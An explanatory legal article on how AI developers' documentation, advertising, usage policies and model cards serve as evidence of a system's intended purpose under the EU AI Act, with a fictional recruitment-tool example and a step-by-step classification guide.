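# Developer public statements as evidence of intended use in AI regulation

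## What intended purpose means and why a developer's words can fix it

Many legal duties that apply to an AI system depend on what the system is for. Officials and judges often decide this from what the developer has said in documentation, advertising, terms of use and sometimes statements to investors. European Union law calls this the system's "intended purpose". US law, especially the law on medical devices, uses a similar concept called "intended use". The main EU statute is the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI systems sold or used in the Union and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems.

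Suppose a company builds one language model (software that produces text in answer to written requests) and sells it in two products. One helps office staff draft letters and reports. The other reads job applications and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. The model may be identical in both, but the duties differ greatly. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, so the ranking product is a high-risk system. Its provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) will have to meet a long list of requirements, which the law firm Jones Day sums up in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) as risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. The drafting aid carries at most the light transparency duties of Article 50, such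 as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss several hiring tools. Under these guidelines, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a shortlist is high-risk, even if the recruiters can overrule it. A tool that makes much the same comparison for a candidate and suggests changes to the CV is not high-risk, because the candidate starts it, only the candidate sees the output, and the employer has no control over it. A program that writes job descriptions from tasks and skills a recruiter has already fixed is also not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. It becomes high-risk if it works out the required qualifications itself or scores CVs against the description it has written.

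These examples differ more in the role the provider gives the software than in what the software computes. For Annex III, the Commission treats the intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under a listed use, and a provider cannot avoid the classification simply by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day still expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU rules.

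### The two definitions

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider means it to have. The definition also covers the "specific context and conditions" of that use. The provider specifies this use in the information it supplies, including instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

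The provider's intention determines the intended purpose, rather than the buyer's plans or the full range of what the system can do. The purpose includes the context and conditions of use, which makes it more specific than a function. "Ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, with a recruiter reading every file" is a purpose in this sense, whereas "analyses text" hardly is. Under the definition, the relevant intention is the one in the company's own materials, so an official does not have to find out what its managers privately had in mind. This makes it hard to exclude a use that the sales brochure promotes, or to include a plan discussed only in internal meetings.

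Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but could follow from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the way the system interacts with other software, such as another company's AI. The definition does not require wrongdoing. A recruiter who pastes forty applications into the drafting aid and asks for the best five may be acting in good faith.

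A use cannot be both an intended purpose and a foreseeable misuse, since misuse by definition lies outside the intended purpose. An official establishes the intended purpose by reading what the provider has published and filed, but to establish foreseeable misuse, the official has to judge how people and other systems are likely to behave, whatever the provider wrote.

If ranking applicants lies outside the drafting aid's intended purpose, then on the European Commission's reading the aid cannot be high-risk under Annex III, however predictable the recruiter's behaviour. But the Commission notes that a third party, which here may be the employer, can take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly for systems that are already high-risk, whose providers must assess the risks from it under Article 9.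 The Commission's draft guidelines give foreseeable uses more weight for general-purpose systems, such as chat assistants. Where a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count such uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable.

During the negotiations, Parliament favoured a narrower benchmark for misuse. Its text, reproduced by the tracking site Digital Policy Alert, measured misuse against the purpose "as indicated in instructions for use". The final Act does not include those words. A provider that advertises a system for a particular use therefore has a weak case for calling that use misuse, even if the manual forbids it.

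Other definitions in Article 3 also depend on intended purpose. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the provider's description also sets the standard for testing. An unplanned change after launch can count as a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

A 2026 amendment left both definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but it extended the use of intended purpose. A component's "safety function" now depends on whether its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Recital 7 in the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that the provider determines this purpose. However, a component whose failure would endanger people or property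 still counts as a safety component whatever its purpose.

### Why the law starts from the seller's description

The idea of intended purpose is much older than AI regulation. In *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published in CEE Legal Matters, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi traces it to EU product-safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a product is safe for the use it is sold for. A plastic mask sold as a toy goes through different checks from a similar one sold as protective equipment. US drug and device law uses the same idea. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an article can become a drug or a medical device because its seller intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Peppermint oil, for example, is a flavouring but becomes a drug if its seller offers it as a cure for migraine.

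One practical reason to rely on the provider's description of a system's purpose is that legal duties begin before anyone uses the system. Under the AI Act, the provider must assess the intended use before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and a high-risk system must meet the requirements at that moment. No usage records exist yet, but the provider knows which data it used to train and test the system and which customers its sales staff plan to approach. Buyers also need the description to know which uses the tests covered.

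The provider knows the system's purpose best but also has the most to gain from describing it narrowly. Providers do not have the final say, because market surveillance authorities supervise their assessments, but an authority that relies on the provider's documents is checking the provider's own description.

Legislators can write rules that depend less on intended purpose. The same 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to recital 12, the ban covers systems intended to generate such material. It also covers systems for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A statement that an image generator is for fashion photography would not be enough to exempt it from the ban.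 For the uses in Annex III, legislators kept the rules tied to intended purpose.

### Three questions that statements help to answer

Suppose the developer of the ranking tool promises on its website that the tool "finds the best candidates, free of human bias". A lawyer could use that sentence in three ways, each with its own test.

The claim that a tool "finds the best candidates" is strong evidence that the provider intends it for selecting people, which puts it in the high-risk legal class. The claim need not be true to affect the classification, because a ranking tool that performs no better than chance is still a ranking tool. A similar question arises for health software under medical-device law.

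When someone harmed by a product claims compensation, a court decides whether the product was defective by comparing how it behaved with the safety that people could expect of it. A developer's public statements matter because they help form those expectations. A developer that advertised a cautious, well-tested system will find it harder to argue that users should have known better.

A developer's public statement can also be deceptive, which is a matter for consumer protection law and, when the audience is investors, securities law. The central questions are then whether the statement is true and what evidence the company had when it published it. A regulator can often act on a misleading claim before it causes any physical harm.

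A system's risk class under the AI Act does not settle whether its advertising is false or the product is defective, because Article 2(9) leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety untouched. A provider may classify its system correctly, meet every high-risk requirement and still run a false advertisement. A drafting aid well outside the high-risk class may be defective. An exclusion clause, which states that a system is not for a given use, also affects each question differently. "Not for hiring decisions" may keep a system out of the high-risk class if the rest of the material agrees with it, and it may lower what users can expect, but it cannot make a false claim elsewhere on the website true.

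### Four kinds of statement

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of document, which different people write for different readers. A model card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's intended uses, tests and limits. Research and safety staff usually draft it for other developers and outside researchers, and it tends to be technical and fairly frank about failures. Marketing staff write advertising for buyers and focus on what the product can do.

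Lawyers and policy staff write the usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the system. They write it partly to limit the developer's own responsibility. Executives and securities lawyers prepare statements to investors, such as share-offering documents, annual reports and remarks on earnings calls. Investors want to know how large the market is, so the company has a reason to mention hospitals, banks and recruiters, which its usage policy may treat much more cautiously.

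A single system can therefore have several stated purposes. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, any limits on use should be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials, so a contradiction between the sales page and the usage policy is itself evidence. The draft's general passage on intended purpose mentions usage policies and promotional material, but not model cards or investor statements. Whether those count depends on how broadly one reads "statements" and "technical documentation".

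### When the duties apply

The definitions in Article 3 have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not begun. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I, but Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. According to recital 40, this was because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published that month, with the rest still in development.

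That timeline dates the amendment's adoption by Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, to 29 May 2026, but the EU's Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The European Parliament (2026) also dates its vote to 16 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its formal title, and it was published on 24 July.

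| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the Article 3 definitions, begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material begins to apply |
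| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for safety-related products under Annex I |

Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to CEE Legal Matters. The maximum fine is lower for smaller companies.

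The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Even without such a change, providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system under their own authority) must bring systems intended for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030. Article 111(2) mentions only design, but recital 177 of the original Act adds significant changes of intended purpose. So a provider that starts offering an old drafting aid for ranking applicants in 2028 probably cannot rely on the grace period, even if the software is unchanged. To prove the change, an authority would need to know what the provider said about the product before December 2027, and dated copies of its web pages and policies from that time may be the best evidence.

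## Which statements count and how to collect them

An official classifying a product, or a lawyer preparing a claim about one, needs a dated record of what the provider said about it. Article 3(12) lists the materials to include: instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. It does not list model cards, although a card is often the most detailed public description of an AI model.

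### The materials in Article 3(12)

Article 3(15) defines instructions for use as the information a provider gives to deployers about, "in particular, an AI system's intended purpose and proper use". For high-risk systems, the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions to state at least the intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider has tested, and any circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs. These practical details can be better evidence than the sentence headed "intended purpose". A manual that explains how to upload a batch of CVs and read the resulting scores describes a recruitment tool, even if its first page calls the product a writing assistant.

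Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider that considers its product low-risk may never write formal instructions for use. Help pages, tutorials and libraries of ready-made prompts then provide the same information, and the definition of instructions for use in Article 3(15) seems wide enough to cover them. Instructions can mislead when compliance staff write them with the risk classification in mind and customers learn to use the product from a sales demonstration instead.

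Promotional and sales materials include web pages and advertisements, as well as material the public never sees, such as slide decks, emails to prospective customers and answers to tenders. A tender answer can be very precise, because the buyer describes a job and the provider replies that its product will do it. Announcements of general-purpose models tend to be vaguer. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced Google's model under the headline "Built to solve your hardest problems" and offered it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. The headline names no task, so it proves little about any particular use, but the list of audiences is good evidence that Google meant the model for almost everyone. Advertising generally shows which customers a provider wants, but it is weaker evidence of what the product can do and may describe features not yet released.

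The scope of "statements" is less certain. The official text reads "promotional or sales materials and statements", which most naturally means promotional or sales statements. The European Commission quotes the definition in paragraph 10 of its draft guidelines with an extra comma before "and statements". With that comma, "statements" is no longer limited to promotional or sales statements and could cover an executive's interview, a research paper or remarks to investors. The comma has no legal force, since the official text lacks it, but a careful collector still saves such statements and marks them as open to dispute.

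Article 11 requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, though Article 3 does not define the term. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, beginning with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name, and the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. The provider must also record what the system is designed to optimise for, the groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, and its test reports, which the responsible persons must date and sign. If the stated purpose is "support for office writing" but a test report records how often the software picks the same applicants as an experienced recruiter, the report is the better evidence of intended use, because the engineers needed it to find out whether the product worked.

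Providers draw up this documentation for authorities, so outsiders rarely see it, and a claimant will usually need a court's help to get it. Its absence proves little, because a provider that considers its system low-risk has no duty under Article 11 to write any.

### Contracts, terms of service and usage policies

In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems, the European Commission adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to the materials listed in the definition. A provider could object that Article 3(12) does not mention them. The best answer probably comes from Article 3(15) again. Terms that explain to a business customer what it may do with a system inform a deployer about proper use, so they can count as instructions.

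An order form or work plan for a single customer may contain the most specific description of the product, such as "shortlisting for warehouse vacancies". It is strong evidence of what the provider agreed to do for that customer, but weaker evidence of what it offers everyone else. Standard terms and usage policies cover all customers. A list of prohibited uses shows that the provider foresaw those uses, but not that it discourages them in practice.

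A policy may also permit a sensitive use with conditions, such as recruitment if a person reviews the results. That is fairly good evidence that the provider expects customers to use the system for recruitment. Bertuzzi, writing in CEE Legal Matters, notes that regulators might go further and argue that a provider who includes a high-risk application in its acceptable-use policy acknowledges it as an inherent function of the system.

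The terms can depend on how the customer buys the product. For its robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers users of its developer tools to one set of terms and customers of its enterprise platform to another. The file should contain the terms for the channel the customer used.

### Where a model card fits

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023), the proposal focused mainly on ethics and fairness and had nine sections. The section on intended use covered the uses and users the developers had in mind and the "out-of-scope" uses, for which they did not intend the model. An out-of-scope entry is therefore an early form of exclusion clause.

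Recital 89 of the AI Act encourages developers of free and open-source AI components to publish model cards, but no article requires them. The Act does require several other documents with similar entries.

| Document | Who must prepare it | Who receives it | Entry on intended uses | Entry on unwanted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Nobody, under the Act | The public | Usually a short section | Sometimes a list, sometimes a link to a policy |
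| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Intended purpose | Risks from foreseeable misuse |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities | Intended purpose | Foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Model documentation for authorities (Article 53, Annex XI) | Providers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Tasks the model is intended to perform | Acceptable use policies |
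| Model documentation for other companies (Article 53, Annex XII) | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Tasks the model is intended to perform | Acceptable use policies |

The closest match to an out-of-scope entry is in the preamble. According to *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, instructions for high-risk systems should, where appropriate, include examples of "intended and precluded uses". Annex IV has no entry for excluded uses. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Annex XII* page and Prighter's *Annex XI* page both list the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can contain it and the acceptable use policies.

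The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2025, so this model documentation should already exist for recent models, more than two years before providers of high-risk systems must have theirs. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes an exception for models released under free and open-source licences with published parameters, unless they pose systemic risks. For exempt models, a voluntary model card may be the only description available.

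A model card describes a model, whereas an intended purpose belongs to a system. If a company sells a chat assistant that runs on its own model, an official can reasonably treat the card as part of what the provider has told customers about the assistant. If a second company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, that company is the tool's provider, and the tool's intended purpose depends on what that company says about it. The card shows what the second company could have known about the model's limits, but it is not evidence of what the tool is for. Brajovic and colleagues made a similar separation when they adapted model cards to the draft AI Act, adding a "use-case card" that developers complete before the cards on data, model and operation.

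The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting the duties in Article 53, includes a Model Documentation Form with an entry called "Intended uses". The entry repeats the list of materials in Article 3(12) and adds "terms and conditions", which supports the Commission's later choice to count them. But the provider may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, so it can complete the form without explaining what the model is for. It can also enter "N/A" if neither description is compatible with the licence. The recommended length is 200 words, and the sample answers are as broad as "customer support" and "variety of natural language tasks".

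The form is more useful for establishing dates. It has fields for a version number, the date of the last update and the model's release dates, and signatories of the code commit to keeping old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model receive the "Intended uses" entry without having to request it, while a national authority must request it through the AI Office and keep it confidential. Signatories do not have to publish the information, though the code encourages them to consider doing so, so a claimant may have only the public card.

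Two cards from 2026 show how broad the public wording can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable 5.1 as "available for general use", with safeguards against certain tasks in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". "High-risk" here refers to dangerous subject matter, not the Act's legal class. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) calls the model "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises". Its examples are "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes", where "agentic" means the model carries out a series of steps by itself.

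These passages are good evidence that each company offers a model for general use, but they do little to prove or rule out a particular use such as recruitment, which an "enterprise process" could easily include. Cards can also focus on risks outside Annex III. The safety assessment in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) measures malicious use and loss of control, and the section on "Capabilities and intended use" opens with the languages the model supports. A later section covers research findings on how complete such cards are.

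### Saving and dating each statement

Companies can change or delete a web page, so the collector should save it on the day of reading. A screenshot records the page's appearance, but the source code may contain more information. The visible headline of Kavukcuoglu's announcement is about hard problems, while the title in the code is "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". The code also gives the author's name and the publication time, 16:00 UTC on 13 October 2026. The collector should record the web address and the time of capture, and calculate a hash of the saved file, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A copy in a public web archive provides independent evidence of the date.

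Translated instructions and social media advertisements need separate treatment. Recital 72 of the AI Act calls for instructions in a language that deployers can easily understand, so a product sold across the Union may have instructions in a dozen languages, and translators may have worded a limit on use differently. Advertisements on social networks disappear quickly, but Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable record of each one, including who paid for it, until a year after they last showed it.

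Model cards change too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the company may update its cards "from time-to-time". The company's *Model cards* page, which indexes the cards, has a column headed "Published or updated date", and every dated entry begins with "Updated". A reader therefore cannot tell from the page whether the card dated 19 February 2026 is the original or a revision. Google has also moved its cards from an older website, so links in old files may fail.

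Cards can also depend on each other. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card of May 2026 refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card, which the index dates to December 2025, for known limitations and acceptable usage. If Google revised the older card, the newer card's effective content would change without a new date, so the collector should save both on the same day.

Anthropic publishes a list of changes for some cards, which makes their history easier to reconstruct. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. An earlier version is at a different web address, so two lawyers could quote the same card accurately and contradict each other.

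Next, the collector ties each statement to a version of the product, for which names are a poor guide. xAI calls its model Grok 4.20 but labels its single-agent and multi-agent modes Grok 4.2 SA and Grok 4.2 MA. The test results in its card come from the single-agent mode unless otherwise noted. Anthropic's card of September 2026 covers two configurations of one model with different safeguards, and its description "available for general use" applies to only one of them. Where a sales page mentions only "our AI", the collector has to work out which version was on sale at the time. For a high-risk system, an authority can check this against the version history in the technical documentation.

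The record should include the first and last dates of a statement, its author or at least the department, and its intended readers. A claim that appeared after a customer bought the product is weak evidence of the product's purpose at the time of purchase, though it may show that the provider has since changed that purpose. The intended readers matter because a remark about what a model can do means something different in a brochure for employers than when addressed to researchers.

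### Whose words are the provider's

Article 3(12) covers information "supplied by the provider". Neither this definition nor the general passage in the draft guidelines has rules for statements by staff or promoters, or for customer stories. The tests below therefore follow from the definition's wording, and a court might apply different ones.

What staff say as part of their job is normally the company's statement. This includes a sales representative's email and a support worker's advice on setting up the software to sort applicants. An engineer's post on a personal account is a weaker case, especially if it describes a private experiment, but it becomes the company's own material if the company reposts it or the sales team sends it to customers. Example prompts on the product's opening screen also count, because the company chose them. If a chat assistant generates "I can rank your applicants",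 that is poor evidence of intention, because nobody at the company wrote it. It may still alert an official to what the system will do when asked.

Resellers are usually "distributors" under the Act, meaning businesses other than the provider or importer that make a system available on the market. Advertising they write themselves is not information supplied by the provider. However, many companies give resellers ready-made brochures, and that text is the provider's even when it carries the reseller's logo. The collector should therefore ask for the partner agreement and any marketing pack.

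A reseller can also take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1) by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk or, as the European Commission points out, by putting its own name on a system that is already high-risk. Since a system's purpose depends largely on what the seller tells buyers, an advertisement may be enough to change it, even if the software stays the same. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether an advertisement is enough.

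Paid promoters resemble advertising agencies. If the provider pays for a video and supplies or approves the script, the claims in it are promotional material. The contract, the briefing and the payment record prove the connection. An independent reviewer's claims do not count unless the provider adopts them, for example by placing the review on its sales page.

A customer case study is the provider's promotional material. The customer describes what it did, but the provider chooses the story, edits it and publishes it to attract similar buyers. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines supports this reading, because there the European Commission looks at a provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning". A story that a customer publishes on its own site, without the provider's involvement, is evidence of how one deployer uses the system but weak evidence of the provider's purpose.

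### A worked example

Tessel is a fictional company whose drafting aid, Tessel Draft, runs on another developer's model. In March 2028, after the high-risk duties for Annex III have begun, an official asks whether Tessel offers the product for recruitment.

| Statement | Date and version | Author and audience | Tessel's own words? | Good evidence that | May mislead because |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
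| Sales page: "Get through paperwork faster" | 10 January, version 2.0 | Marketing staff, to employers | Yes | Tessel wants employers as customers | The slogan names no task |
| Usage policy: "Not for hiring decisions" | 10 January, all versions | Lawyers, to all customers | Yes | Tessel foresaw hiring uses | Other material may promote them |
| Help page: "Uploading CVs" | 2 February, version 2.1 | Support staff, to customers | Yes | Tessel expects customers to process CVs | The feature may only reformat them |
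| Customer story: a retailer "shortlists in an hour" | 20 February, version 2.1 | Retailer, edited by Tessel, to employers | Yes | Tessel promotes shortlisting | The time saved may be untrue |
| Reseller's advertisement: "Ranks your applicants" | 1 March, version 2.1 | Reseller, to small firms | Only if Tessel supplied or approved the text | The reseller offers it for ranking | Tessel may not know about it |
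| Engineer's personal post: "Great at sorting CVs" | 5 March, version unknown | Engineer, to followers | Doubtful | The software can perhaps do the task | It may describe a private test |
| Card for the underlying model: "general use" | 1 December 2027, model only | Model's developer, to the public | No | Tessel could have known the model's limits | It does not describe Tessel Draft |

Apart from the clause that excludes hiring, nothing in the file connects the product with job applicants before version 2.1. The official should therefore next request the release notes and test reports for that version, Tessel's correspondence with the retailer about the story, and any marketing text Tessel sent to the reseller. If the reseller wrote the advertisement on its own, the official should also consider whether the reseller now has a provider's duties under Article 25.

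## Classifying a system under the EU AI Act

An official who has dated statements on file can begin to classify the product under Article 6 of the AI Act, which has two routes into the high-risk class. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I and must undergo an independent check before sale. The official has to test both routes because the Act's exemption for minor tasks applies only to Annex III. The provider's statements settle some steps of the classification and have little effect on others.

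| Step | Question | Do the provider's words decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the product an AI system? | No. It depends on how the software works |
| 2 | Does Article 5 ban it? | Sometimes. Some bans depend on purpose, others on effects |
| 3 | Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III? | Mostly, taking all the provider's materials together |
| 4 | If so, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply? | Partly. The effect of the output on the decision also counts |
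| 5 | Does the system profile people? | Mostly not |
| 6 | Is it a product or safety component under an Annex I law? | Yes for a safety function, no for danger caused by failure |
| 7 | Does that law require a third-party check? | No |

Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A company does not change whether its product falls under the Act by advertising fixed spreadsheet formulas as "AI-powered" or by calling a trained model "a simple calculator".

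A system's purpose can affect whether Article 5 bans it. The Act prohibits software that infers employees' emotions from biometric data, such as voices or faces, unless it is for medical or safety reasons. If the provider offers the same software for one of those reasons, the European Commission treats it as high-risk instead. When a provider gives a safety reason, an official should therefore ask for evidence of it, such as the hazard the software is meant to detect.

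### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if it is for one of the specific uses listed there. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it under Article 7, taking into account how widely people use a type of system and what harm it has done. Evidence of actual use can therefore lead the Commission to change the list, even though it does not directly change the classification of a single product.

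Most Annex III entries apply to systems "intended to be used" for a stated task, a phrase the European Commission treats as equivalent to "intended purpose". In credit scoring, for example, classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system. Software that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is outside Annex III as long as the provider does not intend it to evaluate individuals' finances. Annex III does cover the system if scoring individuals is one of several intended purposes.

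The intended customer can also matter. The Commission does not count an accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering under law enforcement when the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations, because the firm is acting on its own behalf. Similar software for a contractor working on behalf of the police could be high-risk, because the relevant entries also cover private bodies that act for an authority. The Commission explains that without this wording, a provider could avoid high-risk classification by marketing only to private customers.

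Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. It is one of two entries without the phrase "intended to be used". Its definition still refers to the system's purpose, but in the Commission's examples the classification depends on what the software compares. A border gate that only matches a traveller's face to the photograph in the passport chip verifies an identity and is not high-risk under this entry. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it carries out remote identification.

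Providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a product into parts. For example, one module might turn CVs into structured records, another compare the records with a vacancy and a third draft interview invitations. The Commission would classify them as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions. A component is excluded only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

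For Tessel Draft, the fictional drafting aid, the strongest evidence at this step is the customer story about shortlisting applicants, which is a listed use. The usage policy excludes hiring decisions, but under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines the exclusion is not enough if the rest of the material promotes that use.

### Why human review does not change the class

Tessel might reply that a recruiter reads every CV and makes the final decision. On the European Commission's reading, this does not affect step 3, because human review does not change the purpose for which the provider supplies the software.

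The structure of the Act also supports classifying a system as high-risk even when a human oversees it. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight took a system out of that class, a provider could avoid all the other requirements by meeting this one.

Human involvement can still serve as evidence at step 4. If staff complete an assessment before the software receives it, that helps to show that the software only refines finished work. The official should look for proof of this order in the product's instructions and design, since a promise that "a human is always in the loop" does not show what the human does.

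### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system with a listed purpose as not high-risk if the system is intended for one of four limited kinds of task. The European Commission gives examples of each.

| Condition | May qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking files, or marking some as "less useful" |
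| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a decision | Recommending a result in a particular case |

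A system has to meet only one of the conditions, and the provider does not have to assess separately whether the system is risky. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of Article 6(3)'s general requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

All four conditions begin with what the system "is intended" to do, so the provider's description counts here too. In practice, the Commission's examples depend more on the output. Calling a product "preparatory" does little to help a provider if the screen shows a recommendation on an individual case. Sample outputs and screenshots are therefore at least as useful at this step as the provider's statement of purpose.

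A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it. The condition on past decisions allows the software a larger role, since a person may revise a decision after the software flags it as unusual. However, the human assessment must be complete before the software is used, and the later review must consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the software's result.

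#### The bar on profiling

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job is plainly profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

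Article 6(3) bars the exemption where the system "performs" profiling, which suggests that the official should examine what the software does. The European Commission, however, tells providers to determine whether the system is intended to evaluate personal aspects. The two readings lead to different results if a provider disclaims profiling but the software does it anyway. The wording of the Act favours the first reading, and a provider could hardly rely on its disclaimer if its own test reports compared predicted with actual job performance.

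A system can lose the exemption by profiling people other than those the decision is about. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool could otherwise meet the condition on past decisions, but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. A provider that sells such a tool for "quality assurance" should therefore check whether its reports assess the decisions or the staff who made them.

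If Tessel's "Uploading CVs" feature only puts CVs into a common layout, it probably performs a narrow procedural task. If it produces the shortlist described in the customer story, it evaluates applicants, so Tessel cannot use the exemption.

#### Documentation and registration

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. According to the European Commission, the provider should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the exemption condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile people. National authorities can ask for this documentation at any time.

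The provider must also register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment kept this duty, which the European Union described in recital 22 as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. However, the provider no longer has to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. It still has to enter the intended purpose and the condition it relies on. A claimant's lawyer can therefore see which exemption a provider claims, but has to go through an authority or a court to obtain the reasoning.

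Even the shorter entry is useful evidence, because a provider that invokes Article 6(3) accepts that its system's purpose is on the Annex III list and will find it hard to argue later that the same use was misuse. A provider that places its system outside Annex III altogether has no duty under Article 6(4) to document its reasoning or register the system, so the official may have only the public statements to work from.

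### Products and safety components under Annex I

Annex I lists EU product laws covering toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, vehicles and other products. An AI system can fall under one of these laws as a product itself or as a safety component of another product. This applies whether the AI is built into the product or is supplied later as an update or a remote service.

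A system can be a safety component in two ways, which the European Commission contrasts in paragraphs 35 to 44 of its draft guidelines on Annex I. The last two rows show the tests applied to the Commission's examples, both of which are home-heating software.

| | Safety function | Failure or malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the provider intend the component to prevent or reduce dangers? | Would people or property be in danger if it went wrong? |
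| Provider's control over the answer | High | Lower |
| Main evidence | Instructions, technical documentation, promotional material | System architecture, ways it can fail and their effects |
| Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance | No, its purpose is efficiency | Yes, if failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire |
| Software that optimises heating schedules | No, its purpose is to save energy | No, if failure means only discomfort or higher bills |

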